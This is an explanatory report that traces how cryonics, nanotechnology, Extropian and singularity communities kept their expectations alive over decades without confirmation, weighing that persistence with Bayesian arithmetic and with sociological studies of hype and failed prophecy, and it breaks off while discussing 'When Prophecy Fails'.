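# How Futurist Communities Sustain Expectations Without Confirming Evidence, and What This Did to AI Alignment

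## The communities, what they expected, and how to weigh a long wait

Transhumanism is a movement whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. It grew out of several small, mostly American groups that formed from the 1960s onward around technologies that did not yet exist: the revival of frozen bodies, machines that build things molecule by molecule, the copying of minds into computers, and superintelligence. Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In this report, an expectation is a shared statement about a future technology that people act on now, whether or not it proves true. Members of these groups acted on their expectations by founding institutes, choosing careers and, in some cases, signing up to have their own bodies frozen. The groups lasted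 even though very little happened for decades to confirm those expectations. Some of the same people later founded the field of AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

### The communities

Cryonics came first. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher from Michigan, privately published a short version of his book in 1962, and Doubleday published the full text in 1964, according to the Cryonics Society. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), an insider's account by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarises the argument that because chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures and medicine keeps improving, a body frozen today can wait until doctors can repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death. *Transhumanism* (2022), by the anthropologist Abou Farman, recounts that the book came out in eleven languages and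 Ettinger appeared on Johnny Carson's television show, but almost nobody volunteered to be frozen. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Two others survive: Alcor, founded in 1972, and the Cryonics Institute, founded in 1976. According to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024), over 200 people have chosen freezing with Alcor and another 200 with the Cryonics Institute. Ettinger's followers had no agreed date for revival.

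They also had no mechanism for it until Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, offered one. Drexler (1985) explained the steps at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe, in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*. Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold predictably. They would use those proteins as tiny machines to hold reactive molecules precisely in place, and so build tougher machines that need not work in water. These tougher machines, which he called assemblers, could build almost any stable pattern of atoms, including copies of themselves. Assemblers would also make it possible to repair cells, since a molecular computer would easily fit inside one, and therefore to repair frozen tissue. Drexler presented the idea to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

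The predicted dates for assemblers were loose. In the 1985 talk Drexler expected automated design to start shortening engineering timetables in about 20 years, plus or minus 10. In 1993 he told Wired magazine that devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015, a forecast recorded in a database at Elon University. That same decade a Wired reporter, in *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, described Drexler and a colleague designing a molecular robot arm on a computer screen, and looked for laboratories that had built anything like it. By 1999 MIT Technology Review was summarising the prediction as "a few decades". The anniversary edition of Drexler's book, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), opens with an endorsement from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who still expected "the next couple of decades" to lead to full realisation. By then Drexler himself had dropped the tiny self-replicating machines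 for desktop-sized factories, which he considered simpler and more efficient.

The Extropians gathered these hopes into one outlook. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the institute's mailing list. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an Observer report from Los Angeles, describes a young man named Jay Prime Positive discussing the body he wanted to inhabit after he had "uploaded" his consciousness. Uploading, as Bostrom describes it, would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running that network on a powerful computer. Along with libertarian politics, the Extropians wanted uploading, immortality and space travel. Individual members offered dates for when these would arrive, but the group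 had no common date.

A separate line of writing concerned machine intelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this event its popular name, the singularity, and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil reached a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolated exponential trends in the history of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

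In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo writes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that its main goal was to develop a "friendly" AI at or above the human level. He also traces the habit of sorting future superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones to Yudkowsky's 2001 writing. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By then Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a website that published essays about probability and bias alongside arguments about dangerous AI. MIRI, LessWrong and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, made up much of the early AI-risk community, the people who from about 2000 to 2015 treated superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Members disagreed about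 when it would arrive, but their main claim, that it would be dangerous by default, did not depend on the date. This shift from hope to warning later shaped alignment research.

The same names recur across all of these groups. More went on to run Alcor. The futurist FM-2030, whose lectures and books had brought together an earlier circle of transhumanists, was placed in storage there in July 2000. Kurzweil writes in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was the only professor daring enough to supervise Drexler's thesis. Minsky also wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, and he appears on the Extropy Institute's list of summit speakers beside Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all took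 part in the Extropian discussions. In 2006 Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual Singularity Summit through the Singularity Institute. With this much overlap, the five communities' related expectations were probably closer to two independent opinions than five, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them was right.

### Three kinds of expectation

A **dated event** is a claim that something will happen by a stated time. Vinge took trouble to make one. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like his for thirty years. This is the pattern of a receding date, a predicted arrival that stays about the same number of years away as time passes. Vinge therefore tied himself to the calendar and wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". If 1 January 2031 comes without superhuman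 intelligence, he was wrong. (His abstract is less careful. "Within thirty years" of 1993 means 2023.)

An **undated possibility** is a claim that something can be done and some day will be. On the dust jacket of the 1965 British edition of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the publisher called it inevitable that surgeons would learn to repair frozen cells, whether in fifty years or a thousand, and added that "time becomes meaningless in this context". That describes the logic fairly, since a body can be kept in liquid nitrogen until the technique exists. Years that pass without the predicted result do not contradict such a claim. An opponent has to show that the thing is impossible, as the chemist Richard Smalley tried to do with assemblers. In 2005 Bostrom judged that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. The following year, a US National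 Research Council committee reviewed the designs and, in the passage Drexler quotes, concluded that their performance could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence".

A **conditional warning** has the form "if someone builds this, it will be dangerous". Vinge's paper also contains one, warning that humans could go extinct if they can neither prevent the singularity nor confine the machines. Years without superintelligence neither strengthen nor weaken this warning, because nobody has met its condition. It fails outright only if someone builds the machine and no harm follows. Until then, critics can challenge the reasoning or look for the predicted behaviour in weaker systems.

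Only a prediction of a dated event can fail on a particular day. Even then, the stated confidence matters, because a forecaster who calls something "more probable than not" should expect to be wrong fairly often. Good's prediction expired at the end of the century, but hardly anyone in the later AI-risk community saw this as a serious problem, since they had adopted his idea of an intelligence explosion without his date. That may have been sensible. But believers who mix the three kinds of claim can always respond to a failed date by saying the event is still possible, and they may not notice that they have changed their claim. Dated claims therefore provide most of the evidence. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 of them about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, and others have since scored the futurists' forecasts.

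Vinge also described what people should expect to see if the singularity were never going to happen, which is rarer. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex machines. A sign like this gives people evidence about the prediction before its deadline.

### How much thirty empty years should count

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a technology is feasible at all. Suppose also that feasible technologies of this type arrive with a median wait of 40 years, at a constant chance each year (about 1.7%). Thirty years pass and nothing comes. If the technology is infeasible, that silence was certain. If it is feasible, the chance of thirty empty years was 2^(−30/40), or about 59%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of feasibility:

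(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.37

So thirty years without seeing the technology should lower this person's confidence that it is feasible from 50% to about 37%, which is a real loss but far from a refutation. Now suppose the believers had said that, if the technology was feasible, there was an 80% chance of seeing it by year 30. The chance of not seeing it by then, if it is feasible, drops to 20%, and the same thirty years lower this person's confidence to about 17%.

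A believer's initial confidence matters as much as the forecast. The table adds a forecast with a median wait of 300 years and a believer who starts out 95% confident.

| Forecast, if the technology is feasible | Chance of 30 empty years | Feasibility, from 50% | Feasibility, from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 300 years | 93% | 48% | 95% |
| Median wait of 40 years | 59% | 37% | 92% |
| 80% chance by year 30 | 20% | 17% | 79% |

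Whether persistence is reasonable depends on what people predicted. A cryonicist who accepted the dust jacket's range of fifty to a thousand years has almost nothing to revise. Someone who promised assemblers within a generation has a good deal to revise, unless they started with very strong reasons to think assemblers were feasible.

Drexler's supporters thought physics gave them such grounds. Hanson (2013), in *My Critique Of Drexler*, accepts much of the physical argument but denies that it settles the timing. Drexler's method shows what the laws of nature permit, and its conclusions are consistent with steady progress taking another few centuries to achieve it. If Hanson is right, confidence that the technology was feasible never justified the predicted dates, and missing them is little evidence that it is infeasible.

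The arithmetic also makes receding dates somewhat less suspicious. If a feasible technology has the same chance of arriving every year, the median remaining wait is still 40 years after 30 years without it. A believer can therefore honestly repeat "about forty years" for three decades. But repeating it with the same confidence is a mistake. In the example, the chance of arrival within the next 40 years falls from 25% at the start to about 19% after those 30 years.

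The model is crude in two ways. It ignores that engineers must take the steps on Drexler's route in order, which makes early arrival unlikely and the lack of an early arrival even less informative. It also considers only whether the technology has arrived, when there is usually other evidence. By 2006 Drexler could point to new proteins that researchers designed and made in weeks, and to folded DNA structures of a million atoms. Such progress should raise the estimate somewhat, and its absence should lower it.

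### Where the premise holds

Assemblers, uploading and cryonic revival still do not exist, and the people who expected them have waited without confirmation from the beginning. For AI, this was true only until roughly the early 2010s. Before then, its successes were narrow, such as the defeat of the world chess champion in 1997, and gave observers little evidence about general intelligence. AI capability has since advanced enormously.

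The comparison is useful because overlapping circles of people, with similar habits of argument, held four large expectations, and the world moved decisively towards one of them. This does not show that they had good reasons in 2000 for expecting what came later, or that the warning attached to superintelligence is correct. The comparison may also suffer from survivorship bias, because someone who studies only the groups that lasted may wrongly conclude that groups usually last. Alcor, for example, has left far more for researchers to study than the cryonics organisations whose patients thawed.

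### Four explanations for persistence

One explanation is that an expectation can help a group whether or not it later comes true, by recruiting members and giving strangers a common project. In 1985, Drexler told the Lake Tahoe audience that nanotechnology offered an indirect way of "selling the idea of cryonics", because it would interest people who recoiled from direct talk about avoiding death. If these social benefits are the main reason the groups lasted, their expectations should have changed with the audience more than with the laboratory results.

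Another is defence of belief. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people are said to feel, and try to reduce, when their beliefs conflict with facts or with their own actions. Someone who has given up a career or a circle of friends for a prediction may find it easier to reinterpret a missed date than to admit the error. If this is happening, conviction should hold steady or even grow after a clear disappointment.

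Material interest can explain persistence without any inner conflict. Institutes have salaries to pay, and authors have books to sell. Drexler recalls that researchers already working on thin coatings and small particles attracted much more interest once they described their work as nanotechnology. If so, persistence should depend on financial gain, and people with nothing to gain should drift away first.

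The remaining possibility is that some of these people reasoned correctly about the long term, judging what was feasible and allowing for a long wait. If so, their confidence should have fallen by about the right amount with each decade that passed without confirming evidence, and their dated forecasts should have done at least as well as other people's. All four explanations predict that the groups would still exist after thirty years, so their survival doesn't help us choose among them. The explanations can also be true together, since how Drexler promoted his ideas has no bearing on whether his chemistry was sound.

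## What studies of promised technologies show

An expectation can attract people and money long before anyone knows whether it is true. Sociologists have studied how this happens in places far removed from cryonics, such as chemical companies, transplant clinics and firms that make domestic boilers. Their field, the sociology of expectations, is the branch of science and technology studies that examines how statements about the future affect the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe it as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. The field's main idea is that such statements can be performative, meaning that they help bring about what they describe. For example, a newspaper's prediction that a bank will fail can help cause the failure if it leads customers to rush to withdraw their savings.

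### From promise to requirement

In the thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed promises at three scales: a single research project at the Dutch company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that people turn promises into requirements. The membrane case, which Van Lente later revisited with Arie Rip, shows the steps by which this happens well.

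A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some molecules through and holds others back. Suppose a chemist says that membranes will one day separate liquids more cheaply than boiling does. At first, the claim commits nobody to anything. But once it has circulated, a company that relies on boiling has to decide whether to look into membranes, and a ministry has to decide whether to support them. Ignoring membranes is now a choice that someone may later have to defend. As more people respond, they move from discussing whether membranes are interesting to discussing which separations and materials to try. Officials can write a funding programme around this agenda. The programme gives researchers a protected space in which they can work for years on something that no customer would yet buy. It also puts them under an obligation, because they have told their funders what membranes will do and the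 funders now expect them to deliver it.

*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a vague picture of a possible world leads people to name specific functions, which then define a funded project. This process can repeat, and after several rounds the gap between the promise and the working technology may shrink, though it does not always.

In their study of fuel cells, Ruef and Markard (2005) observe that people who are unconvinced by a promise may join in because others have. The television race probably worked partly this way, since even a government that doubted the technology had to worry about what its rivals would do with it.

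The futurist communities went through only part of this process. Cryonicists made a promise, recruited people and built a protected space, but no funder could demand a revived patient by a given year. An industrial laboratory that had told its managers "fifty years or a thousand" would have lost its budget. The absence of a funder with a deadline helps explain how the cryonicists' expectation could stay vague for so long.

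Promises that become requirements can collapse suddenly. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) draws on Van Lente's explanation that as problems mount, advocates have to sound more confident to keep their allies, until the effort becomes too great. Brown's example is British research on xenotransplantation, which means transplanting animal organs and tissues into people. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. If Van Lente is right, outsiders can learn very little about how a field's work is going from its advocates' steady optimism, because advocates sound much the same whether the work is going well or close to collapse.

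Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs who promote a technology gain at once from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public agencies bear most of the later losses if it fails. In Iceland, many people put their savings into deCODE, a company that planned to find drugs using the population's genetic records. Brown reports that its shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value. Material interest explains the promoters' behaviour well in cases like this, but less well in cryonics, where many of the promoters had signed up themselves.

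### What people do with failed futures

People who work on a new technology know of earlier ones that disappointed. To learn how people use those memories, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patient representatives involved in xenotransplantation, and held discussion groups with members of the public.

In the early 1990s, new methods of altering pigs' genes seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs. One leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The enthusiasm even affected who sat on the regulator's committee. An official recalled that it had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone assumed that the field would develop whole organs rather than cells for the brain. In interviews about a decade after the enthusiasm began, nearly everyone described early promise followed by disappointment.

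A kidney surgeon and a biotechnology researcher disagreed about what the failure of xenotransplantation meant for stem cells, which were then the new hope. The surgeon, who had worked on xenotransplantation, expected stem cells to move quickly, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells faced no comparable obstacle. The researcher expected them to hit the "same brick walls", and blamed the pressure to exaggerate in order to raise money. This explanation gave reason to doubt stem cells too, because it concerned how scientists seek funding rather than the biology of xenotransplantation. Brown and Michael call the use of remembered futures to argue for or against new ones "prospecting retrospects".

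Futurists also use past failed predictions to argue against new ones. Charles Platt, for example, reminded Vernor Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years.

This history is less conclusive than either side would like. Surgeons have since transplanted gene-edited pig organs into living patients, starting with a heart in 2022 and a kidney in 2024. These transplants weaken the surgeon's argument from nature. They also show that a promise can fail commercially and lose almost all its supporters without being false.

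To explain the disagreement, Brown and Michael borrow the "certainty trough" from Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The trough is the dip in a graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work of producing knowledge about it. Those who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they see how easily an experiment or test can mislead. People who use or support the technology without producing the knowledge themselves are more certain, so they are in the dip. People further away, who back a rival technology or object on moral, economic or political grounds, are also uncertain.

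Scientists who make bold public claims seem to contradict this model. Brown and Michael reply that the same person can be a doubtful researcher in the laboratory and a confident entrepreneur in front of investors. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because any confident scientist can be reclassified as an entrepreneur. The published evidence is also only a small set of interview extracts, and the surgeon who was hopeful about stem cells was familiar with laboratory work.

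Most Extropians followed nanotechnology and AI as readers, so the trough still predicts that they were more confident about both than the chemists and programmers doing the work. If they were, that would not make them wrong, because the trough only describes how sure people feel. People close to a problem can be too pessimistic about it because they spend their days with the parts that do not work.

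### Measuring the hype cycle

The best-known claim about promised technologies is that they follow a hype cycle of rising attention, disappointment and slower recovery. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, devised the model to help businesses decide when to adopt new technology. The earliest quotation in the *hype cycle* entry of Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, dates from 1995. It calls the cycle "inevitable" and advises companies to look early at potentially important technologies but to wait before adopting those offering only small improvements.

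Nearly two decades after Gartner introduced the curve, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the evidence for it in *The hype cycle model*. They looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records of technologies and found inconsistencies. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, but not necessarily the curve.

*Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares case studies of internet phone calls, gene therapy, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older materials need. The hype cycles varied greatly in shape. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how its specific expectations fitted with wider ones.

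Ruef and Markard studied one case more closely, that of stationary fuel cells, which make electricity for buildings from hydrogen or natural gas. They counted articles about fuel cells in national German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004. Coverage was slight in the early 1990s, climbed steeply from 1997, peaked in 2001 and then fell. In the peak years, journalists described a "power station in the cellar" that was about to reach the market. When some manufacturers missed a launch date forecast for 2001, journalists did not fault them and kept reporting that success was near. The reports became less optimistic only from 2002, and journalists stopped expecting a launch before 2010.

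There were good technical reasons for this. In March 2003 the head of the boiler maker Vaillant told a newspaper that fuel-cell heating would be competitive once it cost about €1,000 per kilowatt. Two months later the same newspaper reported that it cost €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt of electrical output, and that units lasted about two years, compared with twenty for conventional ones. A curve would have added little for anyone who knew those figures in 2001.

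Ruef and Markard also counted the days of fuel-cell conferences held each year, as a rough measure of activity in the field. The count peaked in 2002, a year after newspaper coverage, and then fell only slightly. Conferences take from a few months to two years to prepare, which explains part of the delay but not why the count stayed high. For that, they point to projects that were still running and to a general vision of the future that people had not given up. Before 2000, only two firms, Sulzer Hexis and Vaillant, had been working on fuel-cell heating; around that year, several other European boiler makers joined them. From 2002, as the press was losing interest, almost every German state set up its own programme for hydrogen and fuel cells.

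The same technology shows a steep rise and fall if one counts newspaper articles, but a rise to a plateau if one counts conference days. The picture also depends on which organisations one asks. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that different kinds of organisation responded differently to the same disappointment.

These studies show that attention often rises and falls, but they don't support the part of Gartner's curve in which recovery routinely follows disappointment. A believer who calls a bad decade the "trough" is assuming that the technology will recover, which is the point in dispute.

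### Do broad hopes outlast specific ones?

In the fuel-cell study, the expectation that heating units would be on sale in 2001 failed, but the broader expectation that fuel cells had a bright future survived in the same newspapers. Perhaps people sustain a broad expectation by giving up the specific ones attached to it, one at a time. This explanation applies directly to the futurists.

Some of this is logical. If fuel-cell heating had taken over the market in 2001, fuel cells would have had a future, but they could also have one in many other ways. A broad claim is always at least as likely as any specific claim that implies it, and confidence in the broad claim should fall less when the specific claim fails. But it should still fall, because each failed application removes one way the broad claim could have come true. Someone who gives up ten applications in a row without becoming any less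 confident is not taking those failures into account.

Hydrogen energy also fits the pattern. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares two periods when hydrogen became fashionable, the 1970s and the years around 2000. Both times, enthusiasts adapted the vision of a hydrogen economy to the concerns of the day and to other technologies they expected to make it possible. The vision therefore survived at least one disappointment.

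Xenotransplantation is harder to fit to this pattern, because many of the people who had hoped for animal organs gave up on the whole approach, not just on a date or a device. The pattern still holds if the broad expectation is that medicine will learn to replace failing organs, which could be said to have survived by moving to stem cells. But some broader hope has nearly always survived, so the claim needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which expectation counts as the broad one. None of these studies seems to have had such a rule.

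A rival explanation is that a hope survives because of long-term funding and stable organisations, and that its breadth matters less. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) looked at hydrogen and fuel cells and found that disappointment did the most damage where people had not turned their high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. The two explanations are hard to separate in the fuel-cell case, because the broad hope and the state programmes both survived. In cryonics, the Cryonics Institute and Alcor had the same broad hope as the organisations that went bankrupt, so breadth cannot explain why some lasted and others did not.

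Insiders may also have more cautious expectations than the slogans suggest. *The revolution is conditional?* (2020) found that people working on hydrogen fuel cells in five European countries typically attached conditions and doubts to their expectations, and that these concerned policy and society as much as the technology. An expectation such as "this will spread if governments support it" may be sincere, but no number of years without that support would disprove it.

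### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the closest of these cases to the futurists, because one of them, Eric Drexler, started it. He promised a specific machine, an assembler that could copy itself. By the late 1990s, American scientists and officials were using his word "nanotechnology" to argue for a large research programme. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Federal spending rose from about $270 million that year to more than $1 billion a year by the middle of the decade.

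The programme defined nanotechnology by size, as the study and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can behave in unusual ways. That definition covers much of chemistry and materials science and does not require anyone to build an assembler. Borup and Konrad describe nanotechnology in 2004 as an umbrella term that had gathered and partly aligned work from existing fields such as materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. They add that scientists often found the label limiting as well as useful.

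Drexler's version had meanwhile become a liability. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired magazine that self-replicating machines might escape human control. The following year Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of the federal programme, argued in Scientific American that assemblers could not work. His first objection was that a machine would need many "fingers" to control a chemical reaction, because it would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit. His second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

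Drexler replied that Smalley had attacked a design nobody had proposed, in which an assembler picks up atoms with fingers. Drexler's assembler would instead position reactive molecules so that they combined through ordinary chemistry, much as the ribosome does when it makes proteins in a living cell. In their exchange, published in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make many things, including steel and silicon chips. If assemblers worked without water, Drexler had to say what chemistry they would use instead. Drexler answered that machines could guide reactions by position alone. The two did not agree on whether positioning molecules precisely is enough to control how they react, and only an experiment could have settled the question.

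In the same week, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. The final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already doing. That study led to the National Research Council's 2006 review of Drexler's designs.

This case includes all of van Lente's steps, but different groups carried out the early and later ones. Drexler made the promise and politicians took it up. Materials scientists then wrote most of the agenda, received most of the money and took on the requirements, which were for better materials and devices. The promise was performative in a limited sense, because it helped create a field different from the one it described.

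Drexler's supporters can fairly argue that if hardly anyone was paid to build assemblers, their absence is weaker evidence that they are impossible than it would be after twenty years of well-funded failure. But a forecast that a technology will arrive by a certain date includes a forecast that people will choose to work on it, and the assembler forecasts were wrong about that. Critics can add that funders stayed away partly because many chemists thought the project hopeless, and the chemists' judgment is also evidence, though weaker than an experiment.

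Broad promises also caused trouble for the materials version of nanotechnology. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* studied two fields that nanotechnology was supposed to transform: electronics made from organic materials, and drug delivery inside the body. Open-ended promises were powerful in policy discussions, and their vagueness helped them survive. It also made them harder to fulfil, because nobody had worked out what customers would want, so companies were reluctant to invest in particular products and each waited for the others to move.

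### "Deep hype" and artificial general intelligence

This literature now covers AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system able to do any intellectual task a person can do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI is the leading example of "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived because a product either appears or does not. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so the promise is almost impossible to check now and its promoters can keep attracting attention and money.

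Belsunces Gonçalves bases the argument on nine kinds of uncertainty found in the statements of AI companies, investors and writers. Four are about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", which audiences do not recognise as imagined because they carry the authority of science. The fictions attract investment, which makes them more believable and so attracts more investment. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion for AGI, which has no agreed definition.

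Parts of this are convincing. The definition of AGI is loose enough to let people announce success or postpone it as they please. According to a report Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define it by profits of at least $100 billion, which is easy to check but an odd measure of intelligence. Belsunces Gonçalves also points out that warnings can work as advertising, because a company that says its product could end the world is also implying that it is very powerful.

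The claim that AGI promises cannot be checked is weaker, and some of the paper's own examples count against it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave even odds in 2011 of AGI by 2028. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Demis Hassabis, also of DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. These forecasts are loose, but they have dates. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the spread of dates as a sign of an "ever-receding" horizon. But the dates come from different people who disagree with one another, and the horizon would recede only if the same person kept postponing a date.

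Belsunces Gonçalves writes that deep hype often proceeds "without delivering tangible progress" and calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although the same paper elsewhere describes AGI's feasibility as disputed. AI's later progress tests these claims. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One promise the paper lists as speculative, that AI would help discover new scientific knowledge, has begun to come true.

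A defender could reply that none of these systems is AGI, and the paper already argues that promoters of AGI borrow credibility from the visible progress of ordinary AI. But if progress towards a goal counts only as borrowed credibility, and lack of progress counts as proof of hype, it is hard to see what could count against the theory, which is the same fault the paper finds in the promoters.

Progress does not refute everything in the account. Systems that prove theorems have not brought the "post-scarcity abundance" that Altman has predicted. Belsunces Gonçalves complains that a few companies and investors are making decisions that belong to the public, and that complaint does not depend on whether the technology works. The money may also have helped produce the progress by paying for computers and researchers, which would be an example of a performative expectation.

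Deep hype is less useful for explaining the early AI-risk community. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI's present popularity cannot be understood without venture capital. But the Singularity Institute was at work long before investors were putting billions into AGI, so investment on that scale cannot explain what kept its founders going for their first ten years.

### Truth, and the missing comparison cases

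Most of these sociologists deliberately leave open whether a promise is true. If they explained successful technologies by saying that they worked and failed ones by saying that people were too enthusiastic, they would learn nothing about how promises operate while the outcome is still unknown. As a result, their findings tell us almost nothing about which technologies will succeed. Membranes now turn seawater into drinking water on a large scale, and high-definition television is ordinary. The people behind both went through the same steps, from promise to requirement, as people whose technologies failed. By Bayes' rule, if those steps are about as common before success as before failure, seeing them should leave the odds roughly unchanged. Showing that an expectation recruited followers, attracted money or made someone rich is therefore no argument that it is false. Belsunces Gonçalves,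 by contrast, treats AGI as infeasible from the start, and that part of the paper has held up worst.

The other weakness is that researchers usually choose technologies that were famous for being hyped, and then describe the hype. To learn whether loud promises cause investment or help a technology arrive, they would also need to study similar technologies that attracted few promises. All three cases in *Comparing technological hype cycles* were hyped.

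*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) is a rare attempt at a better kind of study. It compares hybrid cars, which fill up at ordinary petrol stations, with fuel-cell cars, which need a new network of hydrogen stations. Developers of a technology that depends on new infrastructure have a strong incentive to raise expectations, because they have to persuade many other people to build things at the same time. This is a more sympathetic reason for hype than greed or self-deception, and it would apply better to assemblers than to cryonics, which needs little more than a building and liquid nitrogen. But the two kinds of car differ in many ways besides their fuel supply, so the comparison can only suggest a cause. A stronger study would list technologies when people first proposed them, including those that nobody promoted, and follow them all for several decades.

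## What happens to groups whose dated prophecies fail

Fuel-cell heating missed its launch date gradually, through several years of revised announcements, and nobody could name the day the promise failed. When a group announces a date for the end of the world, researchers can identify that day. A failed prophecy is a specific, dated prediction that is central to a group's beliefs and plainly does not come true. People who compare futurists with doomsday sects often have in mind the idea that believers respond to such a failure by believing more strongly and preaching harder. This idea became famous through a study of one small group in the American Midwest.

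### The flying-saucer group of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages she wrote in 1954, a great flood would strike on 21 December, but flying saucers would collect the believers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter read about the prediction in a newspaper. They joined the group along with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

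In their account, the group had shown little interest in recruits before the date. On 20 December members gathered at Martin's house to board a saucer. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and taken the metal off their clothes. No saucer came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the newspapers themselves. They announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the saucers came then.

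The psychologists attributed this change to cognitive dissonance. Believers could not deny that the flood had never come, so they had to ease their discomfort another way. An excuse relieves some of the discomfort, but having other believers around relieves more, because a belief feels more likely to be true when other people accept it. Believers should therefore recruit harder after a failure than before it.

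Festinger and his colleagues expected this only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, set out before testing them on another sect:

1. People believe the prediction with deep conviction.
2. They have committed themselves to it through important actions that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
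4. Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
5. Believers have the support of fellow believers.

Conviction, commitment and support from fellow believers keep people attached to the belief, while a clear prediction and undeniable evidence stop them from pretending that nothing went wrong. If any of the five is missing, the theory does not predict a burst of recruiting. The psychologists still thought the theory applied widely. They suggested it might explain the zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion, and they applied it to the Millerites, Americans who had expected Christ to return by 1844.

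### What the researchers' own papers contain

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists who wrote it knew this. Kelly read UFO magazines from the 1950s alongside Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including observers' notes and telephone logs from a recently unsealed box.

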